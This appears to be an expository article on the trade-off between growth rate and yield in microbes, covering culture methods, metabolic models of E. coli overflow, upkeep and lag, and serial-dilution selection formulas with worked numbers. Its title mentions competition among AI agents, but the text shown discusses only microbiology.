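# The trade-off between growth rate and yield in microbes, and what it implies for competition among AI agents

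## Growth rate, yield and the ways microbes are cultured

Natural selection favours the strains of bacteria and yeast that leave the most descendants, and these are often the ones that grow fastest. But some fast-growing microbes turn a smaller part of their food into new cells than slower ones do, so when food is limited the slower population can end up larger. Biologists call this constraint, in which a higher growth rate comes with a lower yield, the rate-yield trade-off. Which kind of microbe wins depends a good deal on how the food is distributed, and in particular on whether a cell that uses food sparingly gets to keep what it saves.

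### Rate and yield

Growth rate, written μ, is the new biomass made per hour per unit of existing biomass. While food is plentiful, a culture's biomass grows exponentially, from X₀ to X₀·e^(μt) after t hours, and doubles every ln 2/μ hours. The usual way to measure μ is to plot the logarithm of biomass against time and take the slope of the straight stretch (Fernández-Martínez, Javelle and Hoskisson, 2024, *Microbial Primer*).

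Yield, written Y, is the biomass made per unit of the limiting resource consumed, which is the nutrient that runs out first. If sugar is limiting, the biomass a culture adds is its yield multiplied by the sugar it has consumed, however long that took. Some researchers count cells instead of measuring biomass, and the choice can matter because a strain that divides into smaller cells produces more of them without converting its food any more efficiently. A strain's yield also varies with the medium (the nutrient liquid), the acidity and the growth rate.

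*Metabolic enzyme cost explains variable trade-offs between microbial growth rate and yield* (Wortel, Noor and colleagues, 2018) models the core metabolism of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and calculates the growth rate and yield that each possible metabolic route would support. The table compares the model's fastest route with its highest-yielding route, given ample sugar and oxygen, and treats them as two strains, one fast and one efficient. The doubling times and the last two rows are arithmetic from the model's values, for a small culture that starts with 0.1 mg of cells and 30 mg of glucose.

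| | Fast strain | Efficient strain |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate (per hour) | 0.739 | 0.422 |
| Doubling time | 56 minutes | 99 minutes |
| Yield (grams of biomass per mole of carbon) | 18.6 | 22.1 |
| New biomass from 30 mg of glucose | 18.6 mg | 22.1 mg |
| Time to use up the glucose | 7.1 hours | 12.8 hours |

If the cells of both strains weigh the same, the fast strain finishes almost six hours sooner and leaves about 16 percent fewer cells.

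Growth rate equals yield multiplied by the rate of food uptake per unit of biomass. If uptake stays the same, a cell with a higher yield therefore grows faster. The fast strain in the table outgrows the efficient one only because it takes up sugar a little more than twice as fast. In any rate-yield trade-off, the faster-growing cell must take up enough extra food to more than offset its lower yield.

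### Who can eat whose food

Most of the evidence on the trade-off comes from three ways of growing microbes, which differ in how much access cells have to each other's food.

In serial transfer, a researcher repeatedly lets a culture grow until its food runs out, then moves a small sample to fresh medium. The dilution factor, D, is how many-fold the culture is diluted at each transfer. The culture then regrows by the same factor, so a hundredfold dilution allows between six and seven doublings. The lag time is the delay before the transferred cells start growing, and it matters when strains compete. An extra hour of lag sets the fast strain in the table back by slightly more than one doubling.

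All the cells in the flask share one supply of food. In the model from Manhart and Shakhnovich (2018), *Growth tradeoffs produce complex microbial communities on a single limiting resource*, the food a strain has used equals its population divided by its yield, and every strain stops growing when the total used reaches the supply. A wasteful strain therefore shortens its neighbours' growing time as much as its own, and the fast strain can take sugar that an efficient strain has not yet eaten. Suppose the two strains from the table share the 30 mg of glucose, starting at 0.05 mg each, with no lag and constant growth rates. The glucose lasts just under eight hours. By then the fast strain has reached about 17.5 mg and the efficient strain 1.4 mg, so one cycle has raised the fast strain's share of the mixture from half to more than nine-tenths.

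A chemostat is a stirred vessel with a constant inflow of fresh medium and an equal outflow of culture. Here too every cell draws on the same pool, but the cells hold the limiting resource at a low, steady level. The dilution rate (per hour, and distinct from the dilution factor D) is the flow divided by the volume of the vessel. A population that grows more slowly than the dilution rate washes out, while one that persists settles at a growth rate equal to it.

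In this setting the maximum growth rate is only part of what counts, since the cells rarely get enough food to reach it. Affinity counts too, meaning how well a cell grows when the resource is dilute. The standard description is an equation due to the French biologist Jacques Monod,

μ = μmax · s / (Ks + s),

where s is the concentration of the resource, μmax the growth rate when food is abundant, and Ks the concentration at which the cell grows at half that rate. A low Ks means a high affinity. The strain that wins a chemostat, as Rabbers, van Heerden and colleagues explain in *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* (2015), is the one that can keep pace with the dilution rate at the lowest concentration of food, because it draws the food down to a level at which its rivals grow too slowly to stay in the vessel. Yield does not appear in that condition at all. An efficient strain gets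 no direct credit in a chemostat for being efficient.

The third arrangement is a spatially divided culture. The researcher shakes medium and oil into an emulsion of tiny water droplets, with cells so sparse that an occupied droplet normally holds a single founder. Only the founder and its descendants can reach the food in their droplet, so it is a private resource. Once the food runs out, the researcher breaks the emulsion, mixes the cells, dilutes them and makes new droplets. A founder's success depends on how many cells it has produced by the end. Rabbers and colleagues point out that a strain can raise that number by converting food more efficiently or by making smaller cells.

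If the two strains from the table start with equal numbers of founders and equal but separate shares of the 30 mg, the efficient strain ends with about 54 percent of the biomass. This is a much smaller gain than the fast strain made in the shared flask, partly because a growth-rate advantage compounds with every doubling, while a yield advantage counts once per cycle. The experimenter also has to wait for the efficient strain to finish growing. After seven hours it would have reached only about 1 mg, against nearly 9 mg for the fast strain, so breaking the emulsion then would select for fast growth even with the droplets.

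### The tragedy of the commons

The shared flask is an example of what economists and ecologists call a tragedy of the commons. The name comes from pasture shared by herders. Each herder gains by adding an animal, because the herder gets all of the benefit and bears only a small part of the damage to the grass. When all of them do this, the pasture fails and everyone is worse off.

In the microbial version, sugar takes the place of the pasture. MacLean writes in *The tragedy of the commons in microbial populations* that average fitness in a population is highest when every member uses the common resource efficiently, but each individual reproduces fastest by consuming it as quickly as possible. With the numbers above, a flask of efficient cells alone ends at 22.2 mg and a flask of fast cells alone at 18.7 mg. Yet fast cells take over a mixed flask, and after a few more transfers every cycle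 ends close to the lower figure. This outcome requires that the cells share their food and that those that eat fastest also waste more, but it does not require foresight or greed.

### Two other trade-offs

Writers often treat the rate-yield trade-off as a version of r/K selection, an older idea from general ecology. Robert MacArthur and E. O. Wilson introduced the terms in 1967, in a book on how species colonise islands. A few arrivals on an empty island have room to multiply, and there the advantage lies with rapid increase. On a full island it lies with doing well in a crowd. The letters come from the logistic equation, in which each individual contributes growth at the rate

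R = r(1 − N/K),

with N the size of the population, r its growth rate when uncrowded and K the carrying capacity, the size at which growth stops. Wei and Zhang (2019), in *Environment-dependent pleiotropic effects of mutations on the maximum growth rate r*, give the usual argument. Where conditions fluctuate, populations stay well below K and selection acts on r; where conditions are stable, populations sit near K and raising r does little for them. Ecologists in the 1970s attached long lists of traits to the two types, from body size to length of life, and the scheme lost favour as field and laboratory results failed to follow it.

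Microbiologists kept much of the theory of *r*- and *K*-selection. *r*-strategists roughly became the microbes of rich food (copiotrophs), and *K*-strategists those of poor food (oligotrophs). From there it is easy to go on to describe copiotrophs as fast and wasteful and oligotrophs as slow and efficient. *Eco-Evolutionary Optimality in Soil Organic Matter Models*, a review of soil carbon models, does so in a single sentence.

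Carrying capacity (K) differs from yield because it also depends on how much food is supplied. *rK selection theory simplified by trading-off growth rate and efficiency* (Reding and Beardmore, 2015) expresses K for a sugar-limited culture as efficiency multiplied by the sugar supplied, so doubling the sugar doubles K if efficiency stays the same. Comparing K between two cultures therefore compares their yields only if both received, and finished, the same amount of food.

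There is a further difficulty. Marshall, Cameron and Loreau (2023), in *Relationships between intrinsic population growth rate, carrying capacity and metabolism*, go back to an earlier form of the logistic equation, R = r − αN, where α measures how strongly each added individual slows the growth of the rest. Growth then stops at N = r/α, so K is equal to r/α: an outcome of growth and crowding together, and no independent trait of the organism. They imagine a population living with an antibiotic that raises its death rate. If the population evolves resistance, r goes up, and K goes up with it, although no cell has become any better at converting food. On this account a positive relation between r and K is the default, and a negative one needs α to rise more than in proportion to r. (A flask that runs out of sugar does not reach a balance of births and deaths, so the logistic K and the final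 density of a batch culture are only loosely the same thing.)

Yield is also distinct from the ability to compete at high density. The efficient strain in the table has the higher K when each strain grows alone in the flask, but it loses badly when they grow together.

The other trade-off that people mistake for rate against yield is between maximum growth rate and affinity, or how fast a microbe grows when food is plentiful and when it is scarce. Suppose one strain has a μmax of 1.0 per hour and a Ks of 10 mg per litre, and its rival has a μmax of 0.5 per hour and a Ks of 1 mg per litre. Their growth curves cross at 8 mg per litre, and below that concentration the rival grows faster. In a chemostat with a dilution rate of 0.2 per hour, the rival wins because it needs only 0.67 mg per litre to keep pace, while the first strain needs 2.5. At 0.45 per hour the first strain wins, because it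 needs 8.2 mg per litre and the rival needs 9. These results don't depend on yield, so either strain could be the more wasteful. A strain that grows well on scarce food may be good at taking it up but inefficient at turning it into biomass.

### Three claims under one name

A trade-off between growth rate and yield can mean that a constraint operates inside the cell, that genotypes that grow faster have lower yields, or that selection pushes populations towards either fast growth or high yield. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another. MacLean's review treats the existence of the constraint and its evolutionary outcome as separate questions.

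Within a cell, the claimed trade-off is that no way of running the metabolism gives both the highest growth rate and the highest yield. A familiar example is yeast that ferments some of its sugar instead of respiring all of it. The strength of the trade-off can vary with conditions. In the *E. coli* model, Wortel and colleagues see almost no trade-off when oxygen is ample, because the best routes differ so little in yield. When oxygen is scarce, the wasteful routes support growth two to three times as fast as the efficient ones. The relation can even reverse at very low growth rates, because a cell uses some food for upkeep whether or not it grows, and the slower it grows, the larger the share that upkeep takes. Lipson (2015), in *The complex relationship between microbial growth rate and yield*, therefore proposes that yield rises with growth rate when microbes are close to starving and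 falls with it when food is easier to get.

Between genotypes, a trade-off means that when many strains are grown in the same medium, the faster ones should have lower yields. A constraint inside the cell does not guarantee this pattern. In the *E. coli* model, rate and yield rise together across the full set of metabolic routes, because many routes are bad at both. The relation is negative only among the best routes, where neither rate nor yield can be improved without lowering the other. Rate and yield could also rise together across real strains. A harmful mutation may make a strain both slow and wasteful, and repairing it would improve rate and yield without violating any metabolic constraint. A single genotype may also grow faster but less efficiently in one condition than in another. Biologists call this a plastic trade-off, and it does not establish whether genotypes differ from one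 another in the same way.

Whether selection favours fast growth depends on the environment as well as the cell. The two strains described above gave opposite results depending on whether their food was shared or private. A fast strain's takeover of a shared flask does not demonstrate a trade-off, because the strain could have won even if its yield matched or exceeded its rival's.

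## Why faster growth can cost yield inside the cell

A fast-growing cell needs a lot of food per hour, but that doesn't explain why it wastes some of it. A cell that took up sugar quickly and also used it efficiently would beat both of the strains described above. Biologists have two main explanations for why evolution may be unable to produce such a cell. The first is that chemical reactions must lose some energy to run, and the second is that a cell can make only a limited amount of protein.

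### The energy that drives a reaction

Cells use the energy in food to make ATP, a small molecule that powers most of the work of building new cells. Food releases free energy (energy that can do work) as it breaks down. ATP captures part of this energy, and the rest escapes as heat. This loss drives the reaction forwards. If ATP captured all the free energy, the products would hold as much as the food did, the reaction would run backwards as readily as forwards, and, as Lipson notes, its net rate would be zero.

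Close to that point of balance, theory predicts that a reaction's rate is proportional to the free energy it loses. If ATP captures a fraction η of the energy, the cell breaks down food at a rate proportional to 1 − η and makes ATP at a rate proportional to η(1 − η), which peaks when η is one half. A cell that captures 80 percent of the energy gets 60 percent more ATP from each unit of food than a cell that captures 50 percent, but makes ATP 36 percent more slowly. Below one half there is no trade-off, since a cell that captures 30 percent makes ATP more slowly and also gets less of it from each unit of food than one that captures 50 percent.

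*Biofilms promote altruism* (Kreft, 2004) argues from this relation that the rate-yield trade-off is a thermodynamic necessity, and gives two measured cases. In one, *Holophaga foetida*, a bacterium that lives without oxygen, can switch to a branch of its metabolism that makes less ATP. The switch doubles its maximum growth rate and halves its yield, so it must consume food four times as fast.

The other case compares two species that ferment lactate to the same products by different routes. For every three molecules of lactate, *Clostridium homopropionicum* makes one ATP and *Propionibacterium freudenreichii* makes 2.3. The *Clostridium* grows 2.75 times as fast with 0.43 times the yield. The yield ratio almost exactly matches the ATP ratio, since 1 divided by 2.3 is 0.43. The *Clostridium* therefore has to consume lactate more than six times as fast.

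Kreft also reports that the faster metabolism loses more free energy per unit of biomass made, twice as much in *Holophaga* and 3.5 times as much in the *Clostridium*. This fits the theory, but part of the extra loss follows arithmetically from the lower yield. A cell that gets half as much biomass from the same food will lose roughly twice as much energy per unit of biomass, however fast it grows. *Holophaga* shows a plastic trade-off, within one organism, while the lactate fermenters are separate species that differ in much besides this one pathway.

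A further, weaker hint comes from Monod's 1942 experiments, cited by Lipson, in which warmer cultures of *E. coli* grew faster and had lower yields. But warming speeds up nearly every reaction in the cell, so the result doesn't show that ATP capture in particular is the cause.

The thermodynamic argument assumes that the cell's machinery stays the same while η changes. Frank (2022), in *Microbial Life History*, compares the flow through a metabolic pathway to an electric current, which equals the driving force divided by the resistance. Cells can lower the resistance by making more enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions. An efficient pathway with a weak driving force can therefore run as fast as a wasteful one if the cell makes enough enzyme for it. Where another ingredient provides a strong push, as oxygen does in respiration, the effect of the driving force may be hard to see, according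 to Wortel and colleagues. The next question is how much protein each pathway needs.

### Overflow metabolism

Many microbes with plenty of sugar and oxygen break down part of the sugar incompletely and excrete the remains, which still contain usable energy. This is called overflow metabolism. Baker's yeast excretes ethanol (the Crabtree effect), and *E. coli* excretes acetate. Many cancer cells similarly excrete lactate (the Warburg effect).

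Fermentation is a poor use of sugar if judged by ATP alone. A yeast cell gains two ATP from fermenting a molecule of glucose to ethanol, a small fraction of what it would gain from respiration. The gap is smaller in *E. coli*. *A yield-cost tradeoff governs Escherichia coli's decision between fermentation and respiration* (Mori, Marinari and De Martino, 2017) estimates that respiration yields about 26 ATP per glucose and fermentation to acetate about 12. Fermentation yields much more ATP in *E. coli* than in yeast because, when oxygen is present, *E. coli* can still draw energy from the electrons released as glucose is converted to acetate. Even so, a cell that relies on the acetate route must process about 2.2 times as much glucose as a respiring cell to make the same amount of ATP.

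When *E. coli* grows slowly on scarce sugar, it respires, and its yield comes close to the theoretical maximum. It excretes acetate only above a growth rate of roughly 0.7 per hour, and it excretes more the faster it grows. Droste, Planqué and Bruggeman (2026) point out in *On the conditions for shifts in metabolic strategies* that the cell's demand for energy is still rising at this point. The cell starts using the pathway that makes less ATP from each sugar just when it needs more ATP per hour.

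### What respiration costs in protein

Protein makes up more than half of a typical microbe's dry mass. Ribosomes make this protein, including the protein parts of new ribosomes, so a fast-growing cell needs more of them. *Resource allocation accounts for the large variability of rate-yield phenotypes* summarises measurements showing that, as growth rate rises, the share of protein in ribosomes increases, the share left for energy metabolism falls, and the cell shifts protein within that smaller share from respiration to fermentation.

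Experiments confirm that surplus protein slows growth. Balakrishnan and Cremer (2023) review several of them in *Conditionally unutilized proteins and their profound effects on growth and adaptation*. *E. coli* grows much more slowly when researchers force it to make the enzyme that splits lactose in a medium without lactose. It grows faster when they delete a gene for the flagellum, a whip-like tail that cells don't need in a shaken flask.

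Respiration needs a lot of protein: the enzymes that finish breaking down the sugar, a chain of electron carriers in the membrane, and the large complex that makes the ATP. That complex alone uses up to 2.5 percent of the cell's capacity for making protein, according to *Vitreoscilla Haemoglobin*, a review of overflow metabolism. Fermentation has fewer steps. Respiration can therefore give more ATP per sugar than fermentation but less per unit of protein.

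In *Shifts in growth strategies reflect tradeoffs in cellular economics* (2009), Molenaar, van Berlo and colleagues built this idea into a model of a very simple cell. The cell has ribosomes, transporters that bring in food, enzymes and membrane, and it can use either an efficient pathway that needs a lot of protein or an inefficient one that needs little. They solved for the division of protein that gives the fastest growth, and found that the cell uses the efficient pathway when food is dilute and the inefficient one when food is plentiful. According to *Optimality Principles in the Regulation of Metabolic Networks*, earlier optimisation methods had failed to reproduce this shift because they picked the same pathway however much food there was.

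Earlier work had assumed that respiration needs more protein than fermentation to produce energy at the same rate. *Metabolic shifts*, a review of that work, cautioned that nobody had yet shown that such a difference could cause the switch between them in a real organism. *Overflow metabolism in Escherichia coli results from efficient proteome allocation* (Basan, Hui and colleagues, 2015) then used mass spectrometry to measure how much of each protein the cells contained, and found that *E. coli* does need more protein for respiration. The paper's model also accounted for the acetate that the cells excreted and predicted how excretion would change under new disturbances.

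As an invented example, suppose that each percent of a cell's protein makes one unit of ATP per hour when used for respiration and two when used for fermentation. A cell that needs 10 units and has 10 percent of its protein available for energy can respire all its sugar. If it grows faster, it may need 15 units but have only 8 percent left for energy, because ribosomes take up more of its protein. Respiration alone would then make only 8 units. The cell can make all 15 by putting 7 percent into fermentation and 1 percent into respiration. This uses more sugar per ATP, but a rich medium has plenty of sugar.

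### A two-pathway model with numbers

Basan and colleagues' model does not charge the cell for bringing sugar in. Mori and colleagues include this cost, and it turns out to matter a good deal. They divide the protein that varies with growth rate into three parts, for ribosomes, for metabolic enzymes and for sugar uptake. Together the three can take up about 48 percent of the total. The growth rate is then

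μ = 0.48 / (w_R + ε + w_C · q).

Each term in the denominator is the share of protein that the cell needs per unit of growth rate. For ribosomes this is w_R, about 0.169 hours, and for metabolic enzymes it is ε. For sugar uptake, the last term, it is w_C times q, where w_C is the protein needed to take up sugar at a given rate and q is the sugar consumed per unit of biomass (the inverse of the yield). w_C is close to zero when sugar is plentiful and rises as sugar gets scarcer.

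For growth on lactose, Mori and colleagues reduce the cell's many possible states to two. The fermenting state has an ε of about 0.30 hours and uses 2.3 grams of lactose per gram of biomass. The respiring state has an ε of about 0.35 hours and uses 1.9 grams. Putting these rounded values into the equation gives the growth rates below.

| Cost of sugar uptake, w_C (hours) | Growth rate when fermenting (per hour) | Growth rate when respiring (per hour) |
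|---|---|---|
| 0 (sugar abundant) | 1.02 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 0.125 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 1 (sugar very scarce) | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The yields are 0.43 grams of biomass per gram of lactose for the fermenting state and 0.53 for the respiring one. When sugar is abundant, a fermenting cell therefore grows about 11 percent faster than a respiring one, but its yield is 17 percent lower. This loss of yield is much smaller than the ATP figures suggest, partly because much of the sugar is built into new cells rather than used to make ATP.

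When sugar is scarce, the respiring cell has both the higher yield and the higher growth rate, so selection for growth rate alone would favour it. At a w_C of 0.3, it puts 15 percent of its protein into metabolic enzymes, compared with 12 percent for the fermenting cell. But because it needs less sugar, it puts only 25 percent into uptake, compared with 29 percent for the fermenting cell, which leaves slightly more for ribosomes. In this model, faster growth reduces yield only when sugar is easy to get.

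With the rounded values, the two states are equal at a growth rate of 0.63 per hour. Mori and colleagues put the switch at about 0.7, within 10 percent of the rate at which real cells start to excrete acetate. They also compared the model with protein measurements from *E. coli* cultures held at five growth rates, and the protein requirements matched reasonably well. The yields are less certain because the dataset contained none, so Mori and colleagues had to estimate them from their own modelling.

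The two-state model predicts a sudden switch at the crossing point, so it does not explain why acetate increases gradually. *The common message of constraint-based optimization approaches* traces overflow metabolism to two limits acting on growth at once, as in the invented example above, where the cell had to satisfy both an energy demand and a protein budget and ended up with a mixture. A 2025 model, *Overflow metabolism originates from growth optimization and cell heterogeneity*, instead attributes the gradual increase to differences between cells. Each cell uses whichever pathway makes better use of its protein, but enzymes work faster in some cells than in others, so the cells switch at different points and the culture as a whole changes smoothly. Measurements on whole cultures could hardly distinguish these explanations, so one would have to measure single cells.

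### How far the protein explanation reaches

Other researchers have proposed that cells run out of room before they run out of protein-making capacity. On this view, a cell can hold only so much large-molecule material per unit of volume, and respiration takes up too much of that space. *Understanding and mathematical modelling of cellular resource allocation in microorganisms* cites as evidence that the density of *E. coli* cells increases with growth rate up to about 0.4 per hour and then levels off. Mori and colleagues object that cells adjust their volume when their contents change, and that their density stays nearly constant when researchers make them produce extra protein. The dispute may not matter much for the rate-yield trade-off, because both sides hold that respiration requires a lot of cell material for the energy it delivers, and that fast-growing cells can't spare that much.

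More importantly, the explanation may not hold for every microbe. Mori and colleagues note that *Lactococcus lactis*, a bacterium used to make cheese, also has a form of overflow, but protein requirements do not seem to determine how it grows. In baker's yeast, overflow appears to follow the rate of glucose uptake more closely than the growth rate.

Even *E. coli* does not use its protein as sparingly as these models assume. *Proteome efficiency of metabolic pathways in Escherichia coli* (Hu, Schroeder and Lercher, 2023) compares the protein in the cell with the calculated minimum it needs to sustain its growth. The amount of machinery for making proteins and amino acids was close to the minimum. The amounts of protein in transporters and the central pathways of sugar breakdown, on which the explanation of overflow depends, were well above it. A cell with excess protein in these pathways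 could in principle grow faster without losing any yield.

Balakrishnan and Cremer report that *Bacillus* strains that no longer make the swimming apparatus grow faster and have a higher yield. Frank describes how a similar change could mislead a researcher testing the trade-off. If microbes stop making a toxin because they have no competitors, their growth rate and yield may both rise, and someone who did not measure the toxin would wrongly conclude that the two do not conflict.

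### When oxygen makes the difference

Wortel and colleagues set out to calculate the trade-off from the properties of enzymes. They listed every minimal route by which their *E. coli* model can turn glucose into biomass, and found 568 that work with oxygen and 336 that work without it (97 work either way). For each route, they calculated the smallest amount of enzyme that could sustain it, given how fast each enzyme works and how that speed depends on the concentrations of the molecules the enzyme acts on. They then converted the enzyme requirement into a growth rate. Each route's yield follows from its chemistry and does not change with conditions.

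The two strains in the table at the beginning came from this calculation, with ample oxygen. Comparing only these two makes the trade-off look steeper than it is. A route between them has a growth rate of 0.699 per hour and a yield of 20.8 grams per mole of carbon. A cell that moved to it from the fastest route would grow 5 percent more slowly and have a 12 percent higher yield. Only the last small gain in yield, from 20.8 to 22.1, requires a large loss of speed.

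Wortel and colleagues then cut the oxygen a hundredfold. This slowed the enzymes of respiration, so a respiring cell needed more of them to produce the same amount of energy, while routes that need no oxygen were unaffected. The difference produced the twofold to threefold gap in growth rate between wasteful and efficient routes. When glucose was extremely scarce as well, the gap closed, and a fully respiring route gave the fastest growth even at the lowest oxygen level. This agrees with Mori and colleagues' result for scarce lactose, though the two groups used different methods.

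The choice between two ways of splitting glucose is a smaller-scale example. The more common pathway yields twice as much ATP as the Entner-Doudoroff pathway, but Wortel and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the common pathway needs more than four times as much enzyme. In their own model, removing the Entner-Doudoroff pathway slows growth by up to 25 percent when oxygen is low. Removing the common pathway slows growth by at most 10 percent, and only in a narrow range of conditions.

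With ample oxygen, the fastest route in the model respires fully and excretes no acetate, but standard laboratory *E. coli* excretes acetate even in a well-aired flask. The model also predicts a yield of 18.6 grams per mole of carbon, where experimenters measured 11.8, and a growth rate of 0.74 per hour, where they measured 0.89. Wortel and colleagues suggest that they may have underestimated the resources that respiration requires or assumed more oxygen than the cells get. Either error would make the trade-off look too weak. They also suggest that the laboratory strain may not be growing as well as it could. Of seven wild-type strains in a study they cite, three excreted no acetate, and two of those grew considerably faster than the laboratory strain, so fast growth does not always require excreting acetate.

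### Very slow growth is wasteful too

Upkeep, the reason why the trade-off can reverse at very low growth rates, includes work such as replacing damaged proteins and keeping the right balance of salts across the membrane. In 1965 the microbiologist John Pirt described its effect on yield with the equation

1/Y = 1/Y_G + m/μ,

where Y is the yield that an experimenter measures, Y_G the yield the cell would have if upkeep were free, and m the food that each gram of biomass uses for upkeep per hour. The left-hand side is the food needed to make one gram of new biomass. The first term on the right is the food that goes into growth, and the second is upkeep. A cell that grows at half the speed takes twice as long to make that gram, and it uses food for upkeep all the while.

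Suppose Y_G is 0.5 grams of biomass per gram of food and m is 0.05 grams of food per gram of biomass per hour. At a growth rate of 0.5 per hour, 1/Y is 2 + 0.1, so the yield is 0.48. At 0.05 per hour, 1/Y is 2 + 1, so the yield drops to 0.33. Upkeep uses 5 percent of the food in the faster culture and a third in the slower one.

In this range, the faster culture is more efficient. Pirt's equation has no term for overflow, so the predicted yield keeps rising with growth rate towards Y_G. In a real *E. coli* culture, the fall in yield that Lipson proposes for faster growth should begin once the cells start to excrete acetate.

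Pirt treated m as a constant, but later work has not supported this. Lipson lists several factors that change how much upkeep cells appear to need, including movement, the storage of reserves, leakage of substances from the cell, and cell death or dormancy. Pirt later added dormant cells to his account because yields at very low growth rates departed from the equation. Most versions still predict low yields in nearly starving cells, and many studies of lakes and seas find that bacterial growth rate and efficiency rise together. But low yields in such places need not come from upkeep, since cells short of a mineral such as phosphorus may use surplus carbon to obtain more of that mineral.

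### Fast growth and slow recovery

Fast growth can lower a microbe's yield, and it can also make the microbe slower to adapt when its food changes. In *A universal trade-off between growth and lag in fluctuating environments*, Basan, Honda and colleagues (2020) found that *E. coli* cells that had been growing fast could not grow for many hours after such a change, while the same bacteria adapted quickly if they had been growing slowly.

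When *E. coli* grows on glucose, it breaks the sugar down and excretes acetate. Once the glucose has gone, it can live on the acetate, but it must run part of the same pathway in reverse to build the larger molecules it needs. *Universal Trade-off*, Harvard Medical School's account of the research, explains why this is difficult for a fast grower. The cell is full of enzymes for the forward direction and has very few for the reverse. The forward enzymes keep working and undo the work of the reverse enzymes, which burns energy. The cell is then short of the materials it needs to make more reverse enzymes, so it stays stuck.

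According to the same account, the researchers found this relation in *E. coli* across dozens of growth conditions, and in other microbes, including single-celled relatives of plants and animals. One equation described all of these cases. The researchers also found simple mutations that let *E. coli* grow much faster in particular conditions but made it worse at adapting to new ones. So the trade-off exists between genotypes as well as within a single genotype.

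A long lag can cancel a large advantage in growth rate. Suppose that one strain grows at 0.9 per hour on glucose and its rival at 0.6. After eight hours the first has increased elevenfold relative to the second, a gain of 2.4 on a natural logarithmic scale. If both strains then grow at 0.4 per hour on acetate, each extra hour the first strain spends in lag reduces that gain by 0.4. Six extra hours cancel it, provided the acetate lasts that long. This calculation does not involve yield, so a slow-growing strain that wins in changing conditions may do so entirely because its lag is short.

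A stock of unused protein can help a cell when its food changes, but only if the protein suits the next environment. Many microbes carry a great deal of protein that they are not using. Balakrishnan and Cremer put it at up to half of the total in *E. coli*. In cells growing on acetate, transporters for absent foods make up about 11 percent of the protein and the swimming apparatus another 14 percent. When researchers made *E. coli* produce a useless enzyme during the change from glucose to acetate, the lag before growth resumed became much longer. When they deleted the gene for the main protein of the flagellum, the lag became shorter. The swimming apparatus therefore both slows these cells on acetate and delays their start on it, though it may well benefit them overall in the gut, where food comes and goes.

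Zhu and Dai (2024), in *Shaping of microbial phenotypes by trade-offs*, suggest that conflicts between growth and traits such as adaptability and survival help explain why slow-growing microbes are so widespread. A population may also contain both fast and slow growers. In a model from late 2025, *Phenotypic heterogeneity in lag reflects an evolutionarily stable bet-hedging strategy*, some genetically identical cells grow fast but recover slowly when the food changes, while others grow slowly but recover quickly. The best mixture depends on how many generations a cell with no lag could complete on the second food before the first one returns. If the second food lasts only a fraction of a generation, quick recovery gains almost nothing and the fast growers do best. If it lasts many generations, a few quick-recovering cells can produce most of the population's descendants.

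## Models of competition for a shared, well-mixed resource

In a shared flask, any food that an efficient strain saves goes to whichever cells eat it first. *Evolution of microbial growth traits under serial dilution* (Lin, Manhart and Amir, 2019) works out which traits serial transfer selects for in this setting. It describes each strain by its lag time, growth rate and yield, and assumes that strains affect one another only by eating the same food.

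### What serial transfer selects

Suppose that strain 1 makes up almost all of a culture and strain 2 is rare. Their growth rates are μ₁ and μ₂, and their lag times L₁ and L₂. The researcher dilutes the culture D-fold at each transfer and always supplies the same amount of food, so strain 1 regrows D-fold in every cycle. After its lag, this takes ln D/μ₁ hours. The food therefore runs out at time

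T = L₁ + ln D/μ₁.

Strain 2 has to stop growing at the same moment. The selection coefficient, s, is the change over one cycle in the logarithm of the ratio of strain 2 to strain 1:

s = μ₂(T − L₂) − μ₁(T − L₁).

The dilution does not affect s, because it removes the same fraction of both strains. Now let γ = (μ₂ − μ₁)/μ₁, the relative difference in growth rate, and ω = μ₁(L₂ − L₁), the difference in lag time scaled by growth rate. An ω of 0.69 means that strain 1 doubles once during strain 2's extra lag. Substituting T gives

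s = γ ln D − (1 + γ)ω,

and if the two growth rates are close,

s ≈ γ ln D − ω.

A growth-rate advantage builds up throughout the cycle, so its effect is multiplied by ln D, whereas a shorter lag helps only once per cycle.

Yield does not appear in the formula. It determines how many cells the flask holds when the food runs out, and so how many the researcher transfers, but not how many times those cells then double. If a population's yield doubles, twice as many cells start the next cycle, and they finish the food after the same number of doublings as before. A higher yield can still help a strain by raising its growth rate, but γ already includes that benefit, and the strain gains nothing more from the food it leaves uneaten.

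Suppose an efficient strain grows 20 percent more slowly than a fast strain, but has 1.5 times the yield and the same lag. A flask starts with a million fast cells and 10,000 efficient ones, and D is 100. While the fast strain multiplies a hundredfold, the efficient strain multiplies by 100^0.8, or about 40. After the next dilution there are again a million fast cells but only about 4,000 efficient ones, so the ratio of efficient to fast cells has fallen to 0.40 of its previous value. After ten transfers the ratio has fallen to 1/10,000 of its starting value, which leaves about one efficient cell.

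During the first cycle, the efficient strain uses less food per cell, which saves enough to make about 130,000 fast cells. This is just over a thousandth of the supply, and nearly all of it goes to the fast strain because that strain makes up almost the whole population. If each founder had its own food, the efficient strain would keep everything it saved.

The efficient strain's share falls even when it is common. A flask of efficient cells takes 25% longer to regrow a hundredfold than a flask of fast ones. In that time, a rare fast cell leaves 316 descendants while each efficient cell leaves 100, so the ratio of fast to efficient cells more than triples at each transfer.

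### How the dilution factor changes the result

With a larger dilution factor, cells double more times per cycle, so growth rate matters more relative to lag. The table shows results from the exact form of the formula for the same two strains, with the efficient strain rare and the fast one doubling every hour. The last column shows how much shorter the efficient strain's lag would have to be for it to keep up with the fast one.

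| Dilution factor, D | Doublings per cycle | Ratio of efficient to fast cells after one transfer, relative to before | Head start needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.63 | 50 minutes |
| 100 | 6.6 | 0.40 | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.25 | 149 minutes |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 0.16 | 199 minutes |

In every row, slow growth lowers the ratio by about 13 percent each time the fast strain doubles. The rows differ in how many doublings a single head start has to make up for.

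Stronger selection for growth rate does not always speed up evolution, because a large dilution also discards most new mutants before they can spread. When beneficial mutations are rare, Lin and colleagues estimate that each has a chance of about 2s ln D/(D − 1) of eventually taking over, where D is the dilution factor and s is the mutation's selective advantage per growth cycle. For a mutation that speeds growth by 2 percent, this chance is 2.4 percent at a D of 10 but only 0.9 percent at a D of 100, although s is twice as large. *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution* cites an earlier theoretical result that adaptation is fastest at a dilution factor of about 7.4.

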